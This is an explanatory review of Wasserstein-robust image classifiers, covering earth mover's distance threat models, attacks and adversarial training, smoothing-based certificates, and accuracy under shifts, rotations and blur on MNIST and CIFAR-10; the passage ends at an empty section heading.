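# Limits of Wasserstein-Robust Image Classifiers on Real-World Image Distortions

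## What does a Wasserstein-robust image classifier promise?

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A Wasserstein-robust classifier should return the same label after somebody moves a limited amount of the picture's brightness a limited distance. It is named after the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one arrangement of material into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed this kind of robustness for images in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They hoped it would describe shifts, rotations and similar changes better than the older limits, which cap how much each pixel's value may change.

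Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters on labelled images to reduce the loss, a number that is larger when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Three public image collections are used very often: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, greyscale), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

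### Adversarial examples and the usual limits

A network can be very accurate on ordinary test images and still fail on images that look almost identical to them. An adversarial example for an image x is a second image x′ that looks similar to x but receives a different label, according to the standard definition given in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). Two research groups independently found an effective way to construct such images in 2013, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that after more than a decade of work neural networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision.

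Defining "looks similar" exactly would take a formal account of human perception, so researchers instead use a threat model, which is a stated set of changes to an image that should not affect a classifier's answer. The most common choice is an ℓp threat model, which limits the size of the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original image and the changed one. The ℓ∞ version measures this size as the largest change at any single pixel, and the ℓ2 version measures it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In both, an attacker may replace an image x with any x′ that satisfies ‖x − x′‖p ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness.

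This convention relies on the fact that images close in ℓp distance look alike. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that images can also look alike without being close. For example, a row of three white pixels followed by three black ones can be written [1,1,1,0,0,0]. Sliding the white bar one pixel to the right gives [0,1,1,1,0,0]. The first pixel drops from 1 to 0 and the fourth rises from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance between the rows is 1, the largest possible, even though a viewer would say the bar had barely moved.

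The same is true of photographs wherever they contain a sharp edge. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plotted both distances for a shifted MNIST digit to make this point. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) checked the whole CIFAR-10 test set and found that no scaled, rotated and shifted copy fell within the usual ℓp limits of its original, though the pairs looked much the same to a person.

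This matters because classifiers often fail under small shifts. Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker search a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about a tenth of the image's width. The accuracy of standard classifiers fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Later networks do better but are not immune. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop window of ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, a nearly invisible change. The worst such shift changed the predicted label for about 14% of images with ResNet-50, an older standard network, and for between 6% and 7% with DINOv2, a large model pretrained on an enormous image collection. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) let an attacker pick the worst whole-pixel shift from a grid, and the accuracy of an unmodified vision transformer (the network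 design that now dominates the field) dropped from 82.0% to 70.9%. Those shifts wrapped around, so pixels leaving one side came back on the other.

### Measuring change by moving pixel mass

The Wasserstein threat model treats an image's brightness as material spread over the pixel grid, called pixel mass. It measures the difference between two images by the work needed to rearrange one image's mass into the other's, where work is mass times the distance it moves. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gives the intuition that moving some brightness a short way is harder to notice than moving the same brightness a long way.

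To make this exact, first scale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1. Then write down a transport plan, a table Π whose entry Πij says how much mass travels from pixel i to pixel j. The mass leaving each pixel must add up to what the first image x had there, and the mass arriving must add up to what the second image y has there. A second table, C, holds the cost of each trip; Wong and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

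W(x, y) = min over Π of Σij Πij Cij

In the six-pixel row, each white pixel holds a third of the mass after scaling. Moving all three one pixel to the right costs 3 × ⅓ × 1 = 1. Leaving the second and third pixels in place and moving the first pixel's mass to the fourth position also costs ⅓ × 3 = 1. No plan is cheaper, as Levine and Feizi's formula for the one-dimensional case confirms. The formula takes the running total of mass from left to right in each image and adds up the absolute differences between the two totals. The totals here are ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1, 1. They differ by a third at three positions, so the distance is 1.

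Fading the original row towards grey gives [0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4]. No pixel has changed by more than 0.4, so this image is much closer to the original than the shifted one is by the ℓ∞ measure. But 40% of the mass must move three pixels on average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.2, which makes the shift the smaller change by that measure. Wong and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a similar six-pixel picture.

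A Wasserstein ball of radius ε is the set of all images within Wasserstein distance ε of a given image. It replaces the ℓp limit used in the older threat model. A Wasserstein-robust classifier should assign every image in the ball the same label as the image at its centre. With total mass set to 1, a radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the mass to move by one pixel, or 5% by two. In a colour image, mass may move only within its own channel (red, green or blue). This requirement applies to each image separately, whereas *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) and related work measure the distance between whole data distributions.

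Wong and colleagues favoured this measure because the cost of moving pixel mass would, in their words, "naturally cover 'standard' image manipulations such as scaling, rotation, translation, and distortion". Hu, Salman and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020). An ℓp attacker changes each pixel independently of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring pixels change together in a blurred or shifted photograph. Adversarial images from the two threat models do look different. In the comparison in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), ℓp attacks tended to disturb the background, while the Wasserstein attack redistributed existing pixel mass.

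Measurements on CIFAR-10 also provide some support. Hu and colleagues shifted images by 5%, 10% and 20% of their width and found average Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7, roughly in proportion to the shift. The ℓ2 distances were 41.0, 61.6 and 82.6, so the 5% shift already produced about half the ℓ2 distance of the 20% shift. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) calls for a stricter property: a measure that stays nearly flat, and close to zero, under small shifts. The Wasserstein distance lacks this property because it grows with every pixel of movement. Whether a Wasserstein ball covers a rotation or a shift therefore depends on how large a radius the classifier can withstand.

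### Attacks, training and proof

Testing the promise means searching the ball for an image that breaks it. The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It assumes what NIST calls a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the network, and it has three steps:

1. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and change the image a little in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the result lies outside the allowed ball, replace it with the nearest image inside. This is the projection.
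3. Repeat from the new image until the label changes or the attacker runs out of steps.

With an ℓ∞ limit, projection only requires clipping each pixel back into its permitted range, but projecting onto a Wasserstein ball requires solving an optimisation problem. A transport plan for one 32-by-32 colour channel has more than a million entries, and the attack needs a new plan at every step. Wong and colleagues made the computation practical by solving a slightly smoothed version of the problem with a fast iterative method (the Sinkhorn iteration of their title) and by letting mass travel only within a 5-by-5 window around its starting pixel. Hu and colleagues noticed that an attack confined to such a window cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels, however large the Wasserstein ball is.

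In adversarial training, the algorithm runs this attack on each training image and then updates the network on the perturbed image with its correct label. Wong and colleagues increased the radius during the attack. On CIFAR-10 they started at 0.01 and raised it by half every five steps, up to 0.38, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed or after 50 steps. They wanted to avoid training a network that is robust at one chosen radius but fails just beyond it.

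Robustness can be reported in two ways, which support very different conclusions. One is adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. Salvatore and colleagues explain that the ideal measure is the share of images for which no perturbation in the ball succeeds. Nobody can search the whole ball, so a failed attack is evidence but not proof that none exists, and the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists current figures for robust ImageNet classifiers under an ℓ∞ limit. A ResNet-101 scores 71.0% on clean images and 46.5% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. With the same budget, the same network scores 42.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. NIST describes a long history of defences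 that looked sound until they faced stronger attacks.

A certified radius is a distance, computed separately for each image, within which a proof shows that the label cannot change, so no future attack can succeed there. One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing, in which the classifier labels many randomly perturbed copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the input cannot change the result. Because the vote is a sample, the proof holds with a stated statistical confidence, which is 95% in the work of Levine and Feizi.

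Wong and colleagues did not provide a certificate, but they explained why existing methods failed. Many of those methods start with the lowest and highest value each pixel might take and propagate these intervals through the network layer by layer. In a 32-by-32 channel, an average pixel holds about a thousandth of the mass, so moving all of it to a neighbouring pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001. Any individual pixel can therefore go fully dark within even a very small Wasserstein ball. All the pixels cannot go dark at once, but the intervals do not include that constraint, so the resulting bounds on the network's output are useless. Later in 2019, Levine and Feizi avoided this problem by applying smoothing to the movements of mass instead of the pixel values, which produced the first certificate for this threat model.

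### The 2019 result and two ways out of the promise

This line of work began with experiments on CIFAR-10, in which Wong and colleagues attacked a standard classifier that labelled 94.7% of clean test images correctly. At a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the attack made it misclassify a quarter of the images, and at radius 0.1 its accuracy fell to 3%. After adversarial training, a network of the same design kept 76% accuracy against the same attack at radius 0.1, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 80.7%.

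The 76% is an adversarial accuracy, so it depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it, and Hu and colleagues soon lowered it considerably with a stronger one. Even if it had held up, it would apply only to changes within radius 0.1. As the six-pixel row shows, shifting a whole image by one pixel produces a Wasserstein distance of about 1, ten times that radius. A change can therefore move pixel mass in exactly the way the threat model was meant to cover and still fall outside the radius because it moves too much mass too far.

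The promise also excludes changes that don't move mass. Dimming a photograph, for example, reduces the light everywhere without moving any of it. The original definition, however, compared images after scaling each to a total of 1, which erased overall brightness. A dimmed image was therefore at distance zero from its original, and the promise covered it. When Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of MNIST test images by 30, the adversarially trained classifier of Wong and colleagues got 86% of them wrong. Hu and colleagues fixed the definition by requiring the perturbed image to have the same total mass as the original. Under this definition, a dimmed image is outside the Wasserstein ball around its original, whatever the radius. So is an image whose colour balance has been changed by taking light from the blue channel and adding it to the red, because mass may not move between channels.

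The two kinds of distortion that the classifier doesn't cover need different remedies. A classifier that withstood a radius of 1 or 2 would cover small shifts, and Hu and colleagues expected better defences to bring gains of that kind. Increasing the radius would not help with dimming, which would need a different threat model. Some everyday changes have both problems. When a camera turns slightly, as Shifman and Weiss describe, nearly everything in the frame moves over by a pixel, which already makes the Wasserstein distance large. A column of pixels also leaves the frame on one side and a new one enters on the other, bringing in light that was not in the old image.

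## How large are the perturbations these classifiers withstand?

The perturbations are very small. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against a strong attack keeps 57% accuracy when an attacker may move 0.5% of the pixel mass by one pixel, which is a radius of 0.005. The published certificate proves robustness only up to a radius of 0.000223 for the median CIFAR-10 image. By comparison, shifting the whole image by one pixel takes a radius of about 1.

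The papers report radii in different units, so the figures can't always be compared directly. The radii of Wong and colleagues and of *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* are based on a total mass of 1 and straight-line distances. Hu and colleagues multiply each radius by the number of pixels. Their budget of 200 on MNIST, which has 784 pixels and one channel, is a radius of about 0.26. They don't state whether they counted colour channels separately on CIFAR-10, where their budget of 100 is a radius of about 0.1 if they counted the 1,024 pixel positions, or 0.03 if they counted each channel. The certificates of Levine and Feizi start from city-block distance (horizontal plus vertical steps), which can exceed the straight-line distance by a factor of up to √2. They divide their radii by √2 to correct for this, so their published figures are comparable with the others.

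### Why the original attack was weak

The weakness lay in the projection step. Instead of finding the nearest image inside the Wasserstein ball exactly, Wong and colleagues solved a modified problem:

minimise ½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) Σij Πij log Πij

The minimum is taken over images z and transport plans Π that turn the original image into z at a total cost of at most ε. Here w is the image after the step that raises the loss, and λ sets how closely the modified problem follows the exact one. The second term, called entropic regularisation, is smallest when the plan spreads each pixel's mass evenly over many destinations. Adding it allows a fast solution by the projected Sinkhorn iteration, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the plan.

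Every image it returns lies inside the ball, as Wong and colleagues pointed out, but usually well inside. If two neighbouring pixels are equally bright, a spread-out plan sends some mass from the left pixel to the right one and an equal amount back. The image does not change, but both transfers count towards ε. The optimal plan for producing the same image would leave that mass where it was, so the true Wasserstein distance is smaller than the amount of transport counted towards ε.

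In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu measured the error in projected Sinkhorn. They drew two random arrangements of mass over 400 positions, 0.797 apart, and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection from outside the ball should land on its boundary, at 0.500. Projected Sinkhorn landed at 0.267, 0.402 or 0.437, getting closer to the boundary as they weakened the regularisation. When they weakened it further, the computation failed numerically. They also tried a ball of radius 1.0, which already contained the arrangement being projected. An exact projection would have left it at 0.797, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to between 0.356 and 0.555.

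An attack repeats this error at every step. When the pushes are small, each projection pulls the image back towards the centre of the ball, so the search stays near where it started and accuracy hardly falls. On 100 MNIST test images with an allowed radius of 0.5, Wu and colleagues found that the original attack moved images an average of only 0.11, while their own attack averaged 0.44. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the original attack often used less than half of its budget.

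The regularisation also seems to explain why the Wasserstein perturbations that Wong and colleagues observed follow the shapes in the image, which had looked like a point in favour of the threat model. The effect appeared when Wu and colleagues strengthened the regularisation and disappeared when they weakened it. When every pixel spreads its mass evenly over its neighbours, the exchanges cancel in flat regions and leave a net flow only at edges, from bright to dark. Perturbations from the more exact attacks are sparse, move only a few pixels' worth of mass, and do not follow the shapes in the image.

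### Stronger attacks on the same classifiers

Hu and colleagues kept a version of projected Sinkhorn but changed the step before it. The original attack used only the sign of the gradient (whether increasing or decreasing a pixel's value raises the loss), so it changed every pixel by the same amount. Their version changes pixels in proportion to the gradient and takes much larger steps, changing a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass.

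The original attack kept pixel values valid by clipping any pixel brighter than white back to white after projecting. Clipping removes mass, so the clipped image may fall outside the Wasserstein ball. This did little harm while the attack used half its budget, but with larger steps, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues therefore built the brightness limit into the projection itself, so their lower accuracies do not come from exceeding the budget.

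They ran the new attack on the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 100, accuracy fell from 82% under the original attack to 20% under the new one. On MNIST, at a budget of 200, it fell from 91% to 8%. Larger steps alone brought these figures down to 55% and 69%, so much of the gain came from using the size of the gradient as well as its sign. (Wong and colleagues had reported 76% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.1, so the two set-ups do not match exactly.)

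Wu and colleagues replaced the projection. Their attack searches over transport plans instead of images, and penalises each unit of transport cost. Once the penalty is fixed, the best way to distribute each pixel's mass can be computed exactly and separately from the other pixels. If the resulting plan exceeds the budget, the method raises the penalty, and otherwise it lowers it. Each round halves the range in which the right penalty can lie, and about 15 rounds are enough. Their second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which skips projection and moves part of the way towards the best plan for a linear approximation of the loss. This attack also uses entropic regularisation, but much less of it, and runs faster. A final correction ensures that no pixel is brighter than white.

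The table gives accuracies from their experiments. The original attack uses Wong and colleagues' settings, and the exact attack uses the price search. The classifiers in the last row of each group were trained with the Frank-Wolfe attack.

| Classifier | Radius | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, trained on original attack | 0.1 | 95.0% | 1.1% |
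| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe attack | 0.1 | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, standard training | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained on original attack | 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe attack | 0.5 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on original attack | 0.005 | 81.5% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe attack | 0.005 | 81.8% | 56.8% |

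On MNIST at radius 0.1, adversarial training on the weak attack left the network far more fragile than no defence at all, with 1.1% accuracy compared with 63.4%. Wu and colleagues think the network overfitted to the attack it trained on, and Hu and colleagues suspect the same. The original defence did help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 42% compared with 3% for a standard network, although the radius was only 0.005.

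Standard networks are extremely fragile by this measure. At a radius of 0.001, the exact attack reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95% to 30%. At the same radius, a ResNet-50's accuracy on the first 100 ImageNet validation photographs fell from 72% to 9%.

### What retraining achieved

Wu and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result, 56.8%, by training at a fixed radius of 0.005. Accuracy was 82.6% on clean images. Under the exact attack, it fell to 76.8% at radius 0.001 and then by about five points for each further 0.001. If that continued, little would be left at 0.02, though they did not test radii that large. On MNIST they trained at 0.3, and training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5. So the small radii partly reflect how hard it is to train at larger ones, even on MNIST, the easiest of the standard image datasets.

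Hu and colleagues also retrained classifiers on their own attack and reported accuracies at much larger budgets. As expected, their MNIST classifier's accuracy falls as the budget grows, from 81% at a budget of 100 to 41% at 400, 14% at 800 and 1% at 1,600. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy falls from 52% at a budget of 100 to 43% at 200, then stays at 43% at 400, 800 and 1,600.

This plateau probably arose because the attack stalled and stopped using the extra budget. If it reflected the classifier's true robustness, an attacker with eight times the budget could not break even one percent more of the images, which is hard to believe. If the budget counts pixel positions, 1,600 is a radius of about 1.6, enough to shift the whole picture by a pixel and a half, and an ordinary blur that perturbs images by about that much on average already reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 35%. Hu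 and colleagues varied the step size from 0.02 to 0.08, which changed the plateau by at most two points. They took this as a sign that larger steps do not break the classifier, but the same result would appear if the search were stuck for some other reason.

Wu and colleagues found a clear case of a stalled attack. Against the MNIST classifier of Wong and colleagues, their Frank-Wolfe attack left 4.8% accuracy at radius 0.1 but 39.6% at radius 0.5. True robustness cannot increase with the radius, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. Their exact attack left 0.6% accuracy at radius 0.5. They traced the discrepancy to the final correction of pixel values, which worked badly with Frank-Wolfe on this network.

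Another comparison suggests that the 43% is too high. Both groups attacked the MNIST classifier of Wong and colleagues, where the units are unambiguous. Its accuracy was 39% under Hu and colleagues' attack at a radius of about 0.13, but 1.1% under the exact attack at the smaller radius of 0.1. Neither group tested its retrained classifiers on the other's attack. The 56.8% at radius 0.005 is also an upper bound, but it was measured against a much stronger attack.

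### Why the usual proofs fail

A better attack can always lower an adversarial accuracy, so a lasting answer needs a proof. Exact proofs are rarely practical. Most image networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, reports that deciding exactly whether such a network is robust is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems efficiently in general. Most work therefore uses incomplete methods, which may fail to certify an image that is safe.

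Wong and colleagues tried to adapt one family of incomplete methods to their threat model. These methods require the largest value that a linear function can take over the allowed ball, which a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can compute. But they also require checking whether the input to each ReLU unit can change sign. The efficient way to check this relies on the lowest and highest values of each pixel, and those intervals are useless for a Wasserstein ball.

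At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can empty only about a hundred of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 greyscale image, or greatly brighten one pixel by moving mass into it from the pixels around it. But the intervals allow the entirely black image, the nearly white one and almost everything in between. A certificate built on them would require the network to give the same label to practically every image, which no useful network does.

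The problem does not arise with an ℓ∞ limit, because each pixel can change independently of the rest. The Wasserstein threat model requires a way to track the budget that the pixels share.

### Adding noise to the movements

Levine and Feizi describe a change to an image through local flows. A local flow is the amount of mass that moves between two horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels, and it is negative if the mass moves left or up. Applying a set of flows δ to an image adds to each pixel the flow from above and from the left, and subtracts the flow downwards and to the right. A 28-by-28 image has 1,512 local flows, while a full transport plan has more than 600,000 entries.

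Their Lemma 1 connects the flows to the Wasserstein distance:

W(x, x′) = min Σ|δ|, over all flows δ that turn x into x′

When distance is counted in city blocks, moving mass five pixels to the right covers the same distance as five moves between neighbouring pixels, so a long move can always be split into local ones without increasing the total. The Wasserstein distance between two images is therefore an ℓ1 distance (a sum of absolute differences) in the space of flows, and certificates for ℓ1 distance already existed.

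The classifier then applies randomized smoothing to the flows. It adds independent Laplace noise (random values with a sharp peak at zero) with standard deviation σ to every flow, labels the resulting image, and repeats this 10,000 times. Let p be a lower bound, at 95% confidence, on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. After the conversion to straight-line distance, the answer is certain not to change within radius ρ, at that confidence, provided that

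p ≥ e^(4ρ/σ) · (1 − p)

Solving for the radius gives ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)). With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, for example, the certified radius is 0.0132.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi reached a median certified radius equivalent to moving 1.3% of the image's brightness by one pixel. At least half of the test images had the correct label certified to that distance. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002. They scale the three colour channels together to a total of 1, so an average pixel holds about 0.0003 in each channel. The certificate therefore covers moving about two thirds of an average pixel's value in one channel to a neighbouring pixel.

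The formula also shows why the radius is hard to increase. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the sample only establishes that p is at least 0.9997, which gives a radius of about 2σ. The published medians reach this ceiling at the lowest noise levels, with 0.0101 at σ = 0.005 on MNIST and 0.000101 at σ = 0.00005 on CIFAR-10. Ten times as many samples would raise the ceiling by less than a third. A substantially larger radius needs more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. On MNIST, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the accuracy on single noisy images from 95% to 80%, and the median radius fell to 0.0095. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier had 87% accuracy at the lowest noise level, 78% at the level that gave the best median radius, and 62% at σ = 0.001.

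Adding noise to the flows between pixels gave better certificates than adding it to the pixels themselves. When mass moves between two pixels, one loses it and the other gains it, so the summed pixel differences are at most twice the Wasserstein distance. An ordinary ℓ1 certificate, with noise on the pixels, therefore also gives a Wasserstein certificate. Levine and Feizi tried this on MNIST and got a best median of 0.0062, less than half of what they got with flows. They attribute part of the difference to how the noise adds up. In a 7 by 7 pixel patch, independent pixel noise gives the total brightness a variance of 49σ². Flow noise inside the patch cancels, so only the 28 flows across its border contribute, and the variance is 28σ². This makes it easier to tell under flow noise whether a region contains part of a digit.

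They also attacked the smoothed MNIST classifier and found that it withstood a median radius about a hundred times larger than the certified one. The gap could come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and they called for work on both. They used the original attack of Wong and colleagues, so the weakness of the attack probably explains much of the gap. It is still unknown how the smoothed classifier would perform against an exact attack.

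### Certificates since 2019

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) used the same flows without noise. Turning flows into an image is a linear operation plus a constant, and so is the first layer of most image networks, so the two can be merged into an equivalent network that takes flows as input. An existing ℓ1 verifier can then check that network directly.

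This avoids the worst of the interval problem. In the merged network, moving one unit of flow between neighbouring pixels changes a first-layer neuron by the difference between its weights on those pixels. An attacker can change the neuron by at most the radius times the largest such difference, so the budget counts once instead of once for every pixel. Excluding the many flows that would give pixels negative brightness tightens the result further. In a worked example with a linear classifier, this made the certified radius about 1.6 times larger. In principle, a verifier that never misses a provable case would give the exact radius.

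Wegel and colleagues tested an incomplete verifier on 100 MNIST images with a very small, three-layer network. It certified radii about four times larger than smoothing did for a classifier of similar accuracy, around 98%. Based on Levine and Feizi's medians, that would be roughly 0.04 or 0.05 in straight-line units. This appears to be the largest certified radius published for images under this threat model, but it is still at most a twentieth of what a one-pixel shift requires. Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general, because verifiers of this kind scale badly with network depth, while a smoothing certificate does not depend on the network's design.

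Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) also tested smoothing outside images, in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*. They attacked classifiers of electrocardiograms, where mass moves along a line of time steps and the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. When the perturbations were small, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled some of the adversarial signals that had fooled the original. Beyond a distance of about 0.06, smoothing brought little further benefit, although altered signals at that distance still looked almost the same as the originals. In some settings the gain was very small at every distance.

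Wang and colleagues' certified figures are harder to interpret. At σ = 0.01, they report a certified accuracy that stops falling once the radius passes 0.1. Under their stated condition, a radius of 0.1 requires the winning class to outscore all the others by a factor of about two trillion, which an average over 100 noisy copies cannot establish. The test on actual adversarial signals is better evidence and, like the image results, shows protection only against small perturbations.

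Certificates for ℓ1 distance have since improved. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) builds on a tighter certificate that uses uniform noise between −λ and λ, and adapts λ to each image. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on pixel values, this raised certified accuracy by 7% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet. By Lemma 1, the same method should carry over to flows. But its certified radius can never exceed λ, so a larger radius would again require more noise. Gains of a few percent are also small when the CIFAR-10 radius is more than four thousand times too small to cover a one-pixel shift. Much of the field still uses per-pixel limits. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for instance, measures perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm, following earlier work on verification.

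## Do these classifiers withstand ordinary shifts, rotations and blur?

Wasserstein-robust classifiers rarely handle these distortions better than ordinary classifiers, and they often do worse. The main evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who gave the same shifted, rotated and blurred images to a standard classifier and to one trained against their own Wasserstein attack. The standard classifier labelled more images correctly in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Wasserstein training clearly helped only on CIFAR-10, for blurred and strongly rotated photographs.

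### The test

Hu and colleagues used one standard and one Wasserstein-trained classifier for each dataset. In their released code, the Wasserstein-trained MNIST network is LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, and the CIFAR-10 network is the 18-layer ResNet18. Training took 100 passes through the MNIST data and 200 through CIFAR-10. The standard classifiers came from earlier experiments by Wong and colleagues.

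The shifts were 5%, 10% and 20% of the image's width, and the rotations were 5, 10 and 20 degrees. Gaussian blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, in a window 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. The "cost" in the table is the average Wasserstein distance that Hu and colleagues measured between the original and distorted images.

| Distortion | MNIST cost | MNIST, standard | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10 cost | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
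|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9% | 92.8% | 0 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8% | 91.2% | 1.0 | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 10% | 2.2 | 85.8% | 82.3% | 2.0 | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3% | 49.3% | 3.7 | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5% | 91.0% | 0.8 | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation, 10° | 0.8 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 1.6 | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9% | 79.1% | 2.8 | 64.1% | 70.6% |
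| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 0.8 | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 1.0 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 1.6 | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 1.6 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 2.2 | 15.4% | 24.7% |

No attacker chose these distortions, so this test is much easier than the worst-case search by Engstrom and colleagues, which reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. Accuracy under a fixed 20-degree rotation is 64%.

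Shifman and Weiss distinguish consistency, which is how often a network's output stays the same under an allowed shift, from adversarial robustness, which is how often it stays the same under all of them. Adversarial robustness can therefore never be higher than consistency, and it can be much lower even for large modern models. When they used DINOv2 to find the most similar picture in a collection, its consistency under one-pixel shifts was below 85% and its adversarial robustness was below 63%. The accuracies in the table are more like consistency, and both classifiers would do worse against the worst shift or rotation for each image.

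The shifts may also have been smaller than labelled. A shift of 20% of the 28-pixel image width would move a digit 5.6 pixels. MNIST digits have a black border, so they would lose little brightness at the edge, and the Wasserstein distance should be close to 5.6, but the measured average was 4.2. The two smaller shifts fall short by a similar proportion, at 1.0 instead of 1.4 and 2.2 instead of 2.8. The software may have picked a random shift up to the stated limit for each image. Random shifts along both axes would average 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 pixels, close to the measured distances.

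### Absolute and retained accuracy

Hu and colleagues concluded that Wasserstein training helped only with blur on CIFAR-10. Judged by accuracy, that is nearly right, but it omits the 20-degree rotation on CIFAR-10, where the Wasserstein-trained classifier scored 70.6% and the standard one 64.1%. That lead is about 650 of the 10,000 test images, far more than chance in the choice of test images would produce. The one-point lead on MNIST digits shifted by 20% is small enough to be chance.

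Wasserstein training looks better if each classifier's accuracy on distorted images is compared with its own accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein-trained classifier kept 98%, 96% and 84% of its clean accuracy at the three rotation angles, while the standard classifier kept 97%, 91% and 68%. Under the 3-pixel blur, the Wasserstein-trained classifier kept 82% and the standard one kept 37%. By this measure, Wasserstein training helped with every rotation and every blur on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it helped only with the 10% and 20% shifts. Under a 20-degree rotation, the Wasserstein-trained MNIST classifier kept 85% of its clean accuracy and the standard one kept 93%.

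However, retained accuracy favors a classifier that is less accurate on clean images. The clean images that the Wasserstein-trained classifier gets wrong are probably the harder ones, and a standard classifier would misclassify many of them once they were rotated. A fairer comparison would use only images that both classifiers label correctly when clean, but the published totals are not detailed enough to make it.

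For someone choosing between the two, the absolute figures and how often distortions occur matter more. Suppose some CIFAR-10 photographs have a 3-pixel blur and the rest are clean. The Wasserstein-trained classifier gains 34.4 points on the blurred ones and loses 10.4 on the clean ones, so it gets more right overall only if more than 23% are blurred. With 20-degree rotations instead of blur, that threshold rises to 62%.

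The CIFAR-10 shifts are a weak test of Wasserstein training because the standard classifier lost only 0.3 points under the two smaller shifts and 1.2 under the largest, which left almost nothing to improve. CIFAR-10 networks usually train on randomly shifted copies of the images, which is probably why they handle shifts well. Hu and colleagues themselves say that training on distorted copies works well against a known, narrow set of changes such as shifts and rotations.

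### How the costs compare with the radii

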